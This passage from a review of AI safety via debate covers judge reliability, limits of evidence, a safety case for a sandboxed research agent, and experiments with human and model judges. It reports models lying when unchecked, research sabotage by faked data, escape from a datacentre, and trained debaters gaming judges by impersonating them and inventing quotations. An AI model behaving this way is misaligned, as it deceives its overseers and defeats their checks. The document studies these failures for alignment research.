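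If a dishonest Alice knows which tests the judge will refuse, she can arrange her argument so that only one of those tests would expose its false step. The judge could reject every argument that depends on an untestable claim, but then an honest Alice also loses whenever a true answer depends on one. Most people would accept that drawback for a question about a bridge. For a question such as whether a new virus would spread between people, where the direct test is unacceptable, it could leave the judge with no answer.

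### Simulations as evidence

Alice might offer a computer simulation in place of the load test. Suppose her program predicts that the joint will fail at 330 kilonewtons, above the 300 in question. The debaters can settle whether the program gives that figure, because Bob can point to any step she ran incorrectly. But the program may treat timber as more elastic than it is, and checking its steps would not reveal that.

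The debaters therefore argue about how well the simulator matches reality. Alice might say that laboratories have pulled apart 40 earlier joints and none failed more than 5 percent below the simulator's prediction. If the same holds for the new joint, it will carry at least 313 kilonewtons. But if some of the 40 failed 15 percent below the prediction, the new joint might fail at 281 kilonewtons, and the simulation doesn't settle the question.

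Bob can look for the worst of the 40 results, and the judge can check it in the laboratory's records. He can also object that all 40 joints used thinner timber, which is the same disagreement that led to the load test. The simulation has not settled that disagreement, but it may have made it easier to settle, if both debaters agree that pulling on a small block of thick timber would show whether the program handles thickness correctly.

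Alice can also exploit a simulator's settings. If the coefficient of friction between timber and steel could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, she can try many values and report the one that gives the strongest joint, much as she could pick a lucky run of noise. The natural remedy is to let Bob choose the value, so that Alice's claim has to hold across the whole plausible range. If they disagree about the range, someone has to measure the friction.

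### Facts that nobody can explain

A debater may know that something is true without knowing why. Barnes and colleagues encountered this when choosing physics puzzles for debates between people. One puzzle was about a counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed beyond doubt what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues set the question aside and wrote that they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater's only argument is "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence".

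The slinky question is easy to settle as a question of fact if the debaters may show the judge a genuine video. Barnes and colleagues stopped using it because they wanted to test whether debaters could explain difficult reasoning, and there was no reasoning to explain. Factual questions are harder for AI systems to debate when the evidence is no longer available to show, as with the rules of thumb that a model picks up from its training data.

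Buhl and colleagues think this could be common in AI research, where experienced researchers may have a sense of which plans are promising but find it hard to defend step by step. Turning such knowledge into an argument might also require an extremely large tree of claims, which would make the honest strategy harder to find in training.

One partial solution is to check the model's record, as we would for an instrument. If Alice has correctly predicted the outcomes of 180 out of 200 experiments, the judge has some reason to be about 90 percent confident in her next prediction, even if Alice can't explain it. The debaters can then argue about whether the new experiment resembles the earlier ones. This is the same argument as for the simulator, but it is weaker here because a deceptive model, unlike the simulator, might answer honestly whenever it expects a check and lie when it doesn't.

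### Studies that take generations

The blog post *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives an extreme example of evidence that takes a long time to gather. To settle a dispute about nature and nurture with confidence, a debater might have to run studies over several generations. The post also describes a scenario in which you travel back to 1800 and try to convince someone that you played the video game Fortnite this morning. You would have to establish that electricity, computers and the internet exist, against an opponent as well informed as you are.

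Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed much of this in the comments, and the author revised the post in response. Shah pointed out that the judge doesn't have to understand everything the claim depends on. The full justification may be an enormous tree, but the opponent has to pick one branch to attack and can't return to the others. The debate about Fortnite could end with a claim that someone in 1800 can check, for example that rubbed amber attracts scraps of paper. The author accepted this, but still thought debate could run into practical problems when a question takes many generations to explain.

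Shah's reply works for Fortnite, where the difficulty is the length of the explanation. It works less well for the study of several generations, because the data don't exist yet. Every branch of the tree has to end in something the judge can check. If the dispute comes down to how children born this year will turn out at 60, the judge can't check it this year. The debaters can narrow the question by using records of earlier generations, but they then have to argue about whether those generations are a good guide to this one.

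The author also worried about a case in which accepted physics is wrong and both debaters know it. The liar can argue within the accepted theory and sound more plausible, so a judge who stops early will reward the lie. Shah agreed that this would happen in a short debate. The exchange still persuaded the author that refuting a lie is often easier than they had assumed in the post, because the honest debater can first point out where the accepted theory fails and then introduce the new one slowly. This should be easiest when the accepted theory makes a wrong prediction that the judge can test.

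### A domain where tests are cheap

Buhl and colleagues avoid many of these problems by limiting the questions. Their safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent may work on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, but not on questions that involve value judgments. One example is how a program that operates a computer should store the context of its task. They expect that answering such a question would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting computing time for experiments.

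One copy of the system advises the researchers and can't run code. Another works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A version of the model trained to check papers debates each one several times, and the researchers use the paper only if it passes every time.

This domain suits debate because most of the relevant facts are about software. If Bob doubts an experimental result, someone can often rerun the experiment in hours, without having to build anything physical or wait years for an outcome. But the agent also produces the evidence, and Buhl and colleagues list faked data and misleading experiments among the ways it could sabotage research. The judge can rely on a result only if the agent could not have altered the record, or if a rerun outside the agent's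 control gives the same result.

They don't give a number for the error rate they would tolerate, ε. It has to be low enough that the agent can't make Z harmful mistakes in one run, where Z is the number needed for successful sabotage. They assume that every mistake does as much damage as possible. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and Z is 20. If each action has an independent 1 percent chance of being a mistake, about 0.3 percent of runs contain 20 or more mistakes. At 2 percent, slightly more than half do. An error rate that is tolerable for one task may therefore be far too high for another.

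However, a saboteur's mistakes would not be independent. An average error rate of 1 percent allows 1,000 mistakes over 100 such runs, and 20 in the same run would be enough. Buhl and colleagues intend to keep the error rate down by continuing to train the agent during use, and to use the resets to stop it from coordinating across runs. They acknowledge that the training might interfere with the resets and that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

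*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases of this kind have moved away from established practice in the industries where the idea began. Engineers there use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases are mostly used to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who choose the setting and the training method with the safety argument in mind and continue training after release. But they work through only one of the three dangers they identify, sabotaged research papers. Malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre would still need similar arguments.

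## How well do real judges and debaters fit the assumptions?

The theorems about debate all assume that the judge rules correctly on small claims, that each debater is strong enough to find the other's mistakes, and that training brings both debaters close to their best possible play. Experimenters have tested these assumptions with image classifiers, people and language models. They have studied the judge most and debaters of unequal strength least.

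### Judges who see only part of the evidence

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits tested mainly the judge, because both debaters played close to their best. Irving and colleagues used search programs as debaters instead of training them, and these programs could query the judge freely and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. When the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit in advance, debate with six pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

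Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest program won 68.4 percent of games when it moved second but only 51.0 percent when it moved first, because a liar who moves last can choose whichever wrong digit fits the pixels already revealed. With commitment, the honest program won 86.7 percent when it moved second and 83.8 percent when it moved first.

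Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a rerun that also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses both the answer and the evidence. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, searching harder made the adviser's answers less accurate, because it found cells that misled the judge. Debate prevented this decline, but was never more than 2.9 percent better than an adviser that did not search.

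The experimenters then trained the judge on the cells that each method produced. On the digits, the judge reached 95.8 percent accuracy with a single adviser and at most 92.3 percent with debate. So Bob mainly protected a naive judge from exploitation, and was hardly needed once the judge had learned how the evidence was chosen. Anthropic (2023) also trained judges, using debates about questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Developers can't do this directly for the questions that debate is meant for, because nobody knows the answers.

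### People judging physics puzzles

Barnes and colleagues tested human judges at OpenAI in 2019. One person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes, but free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

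Dishonest debaters often escaped by being evasive. One who was losing on a question about ice of varying density asked what "varying" meant, then posed a new question to change the subject. Dishonest debaters also did well if they set up the problem first. They could divide it in a misleading way, make only true statements within that framework, and still lead the judge to the wrong answer.

Barnes and colleagues responded by limiting each round to one disputed claim, but debaters could then exploit ambiguous wording. One debater argued that an iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

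Cross-examination exposed such switches and seemed to help in practice. The next obstacle was long arguments whose flaw neither debater could find, which Barnes and Christiano later called obfuscated arguments. In these debates, it was therefore harder to get the debaters to a small claim with one clear meaning than for the judges to rule on one.

### The first language-model studies

Most language-model studies of 2023 and 2024 hid a story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when people argued, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that it did not when GPT-4 argued. Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem. Carro and colleagues report that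 on those tasks debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

The choice of baseline affects how good debate looks. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one comparison believed a lone adviser about 90 percent of the time, which made this baseline, called consultancy, look unnecessarily weak. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with a better calibrated judge. Training a model to win debates against itself raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, but training single advisers brought no significant gain.

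Human judges' own knowledge can also distort the results. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier successes of simple oversight methods and found that the human overseers probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, so Bob may lose if his reply relies on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge doesn't believe.

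Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower claim that people with this belief would be likely to judge differently, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

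This is encouraging, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 judges in each of five conditions, chance could also explain the nine-point difference between the final scores. Even 57.6 percent is far below what the theorems require, although the judges were assessing whole disputes rather than the small claims at the end of a longer debate.

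Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. Carro and colleagues found that combining people's votes, weighted by their stated confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Those who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

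Language models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. When a prompt gave Sonnet 4 the false belief, its accuracy was 13 percent before the debate and 8 percent after. A model with such a prompt may just be following instructions, so this is poor evidence about stubborn beliefs. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 without the prompt is more worrying for developers who want to replace human judges with models during training.

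### Errors that do not average out

Adding judges reduces random errors. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 judges is right about 98 percent of the time. But if 60 percent of all possible judges share a misconception, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a panel of language models from three to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but it didn't help panels of seven copies of the same model.

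A low average error rate is not enough either, because debaters can look for the errors. Suppose a judge always rules wrongly on the same 1% of small claims. If Alice learns which claims these are, she can build an argument whose only false step is one of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems that do research are trained against human reviewers, their mistakes concentrate where the reviewers are least likely to catch them.

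In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a protocol for this case. It assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. If H(x) is the human answer to question x, and μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

Pr_{x∼μ}[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε.

The protocol adds a power for Bob to an ordinary debate.

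1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides the answer himself.

With unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions are wrong. If she relies on a common misconception, Bob marks the questions it affects and corrects the answers. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, μ gives these 99 questions equal weight, and ε is 10 percent. Bob can reverse nine answers, so Alice still wins if 66 papers support her claim but loses if only 55 do, even though the claim is still true.

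The result depends heavily on μ. If μ covers all the questions that people ordinarily answer, the 99 questions might make up a millionth of it, and Bob could overturn every one. A commenter on the post raises this objection using questions about whether computer programs halt. Trained debaters could also steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong, even if people rarely err on ordinary ones. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe which questions those are, but would still have to assume that people usually answer them correctly.

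Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The software asks Cliff whether to mark each question, resetting him each time, as in cross-examination. It also samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to think through a great deal before the debate starts, and Irving leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

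Someone also has to choose ε. One suggestion, made in a reply to the commenter, is to compare ordinary rulings with those of expert teams who take more time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the real error rate.

### Debaters of unequal strength

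Most experiments use the same model for both debaters, so they provide little direct evidence about unequal ones. Elasky and colleagues examined a related question, whether Bob is better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer. Alice solved a coding or logic problem, Bob agreed or disagreed with her solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, Alice argued for her solution without a critic. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

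| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Bob was clearly better than the judge at classifying solutions in these pairings, and the judge checked his objections. In the other two, Bob was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what he said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems and described the requirement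 for debate to help as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, and a single critique from Bob provided nearly all the benefit. In the theory, longer debates let a judge settle harder questions, so tasks where one objection is enough don't test that part of the theory.

Even two copies of a model can be unequal if the rules favour one role. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was biased towards long answers, so Bob wrote longer and longer critiques until he won on almost every problem. They restored the balance by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

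### What training does to the debaters

Kenton and colleagues gave the clearest evidence so far that training on debates can help. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge rewarded Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob. Neither method used the correct answers during training, but the experimenters used them afterwards to measure accuracy.

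Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained passages in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

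But Bob did not become honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, even when prompted to. He pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations. A rebuttal from Alice then improved the judge's decisions and Alice's own accuracy, though her rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

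In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob using the correct answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The theorems exclude the possibility that Bob knows Alice is wrong but can't convince the judge, because they assume that the judge rules correctly once the debate has reached a small enough claim.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes similar behaviour in a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Alice solved mathematics problems, and Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format he agreed with Alice and then attacked her in his final turn, when she could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Alice's accuracy improved anyway, apparently because better solutions were still more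 likely to be accepted. These results come from one training run per method.

It is unclear how much training Bob needs. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training by generating up to 20 responses and keeping the most successful one. On ten coding questions, when Alice faced the judge alone, selecting her solutions this way made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding Bob removed this effect, and selecting his best critiques brought no significant further gain. But when Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic in preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline. The results may differ because long training gives Alice far more opportunity to find a fixed critic's weaknesses than 20 attempts do.

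### Why training may miss an honest equilibrium

If the judge makes systematic errors, dishonesty can be a debater's best reply, and perfect training will then lead to a dishonest equilibrium. Training may also cycle, with Bob forgetting how to catch one kind of lie while he learns to catch another. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by having earlier and later versions of their debaters play each other. Both roles improved at first and levelled off by about 40 percent of the way through training, without clear signs of cycling.

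Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study whether players can learn such games efficiently at all. If a statement is n bits long, each debater chooses among N = 2^n possible statements, far too many to try one by one. They measure learning by "regret", the extra reward a player would have earned by making the single best statement in every round. Let x_t be Alice's statement in round t, y_t Bob's, and u her reward. After T rounds, her regret is

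R_T = max_k Σ_t [u(k, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t)],

where k ranges over all N statements. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues assume that a debater has an oracle that finds the best statement against everything the opponent has said so far. Earlier work had shown that, even with such an oracle, an efficient learner's worst-case regret is on the order of √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For statements of 1,000 bits, √N is about 10^150. An opponent can exploit a player who always gives the best reply to the past, because that player is predictable. If the oracle first adds random noise to the rewards, a known method reduces the expected regret over T rounds to the order of √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit statements, the average regret per round then falls to 0.01 after about seven million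 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Their new algorithm achieves the same rate for a second kind of regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular statement with another every time they used it. This matters mostly for games that are not zero-sum, such as debates that Alice and Bob can both win.

The theorem counts each call to the oracle as one step, although finding the best statement is the hardest part of a real debate. It also applies only to play averaged over all rounds, so the last version of a model may still be far from equilibrium. And it doesn't show that the equilibrium is honest, which depends on the judge.

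Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on a set of 100 reading questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters saw noisy scores and varied their wording at random (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, since they tried three kinds of noise and only the combination gave a significant result. They also didn't train the models.

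Guan and Hou trained models to test prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. Larger language models ruled on the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained Bob, the estimator, to match those rulings, and gave Alice, the prover, more reward for subclaims that he misjudged. After up to 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy was still around 60 percent and Alice's model had barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob gave probabilities close to one half even though he could read the passage.

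Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were too weak to produce sensible subclaims and the debates were shallow. Training Bob on the rulings also departs from the original protocol, which rewards him only through the game. If Alice's model hardly changes, the experiment doesn't show what successful training would produce. Guan and Hou recommend first training Bob on subclaims with reliable answers, and training the two debaters together only once his probabilities are accurate.
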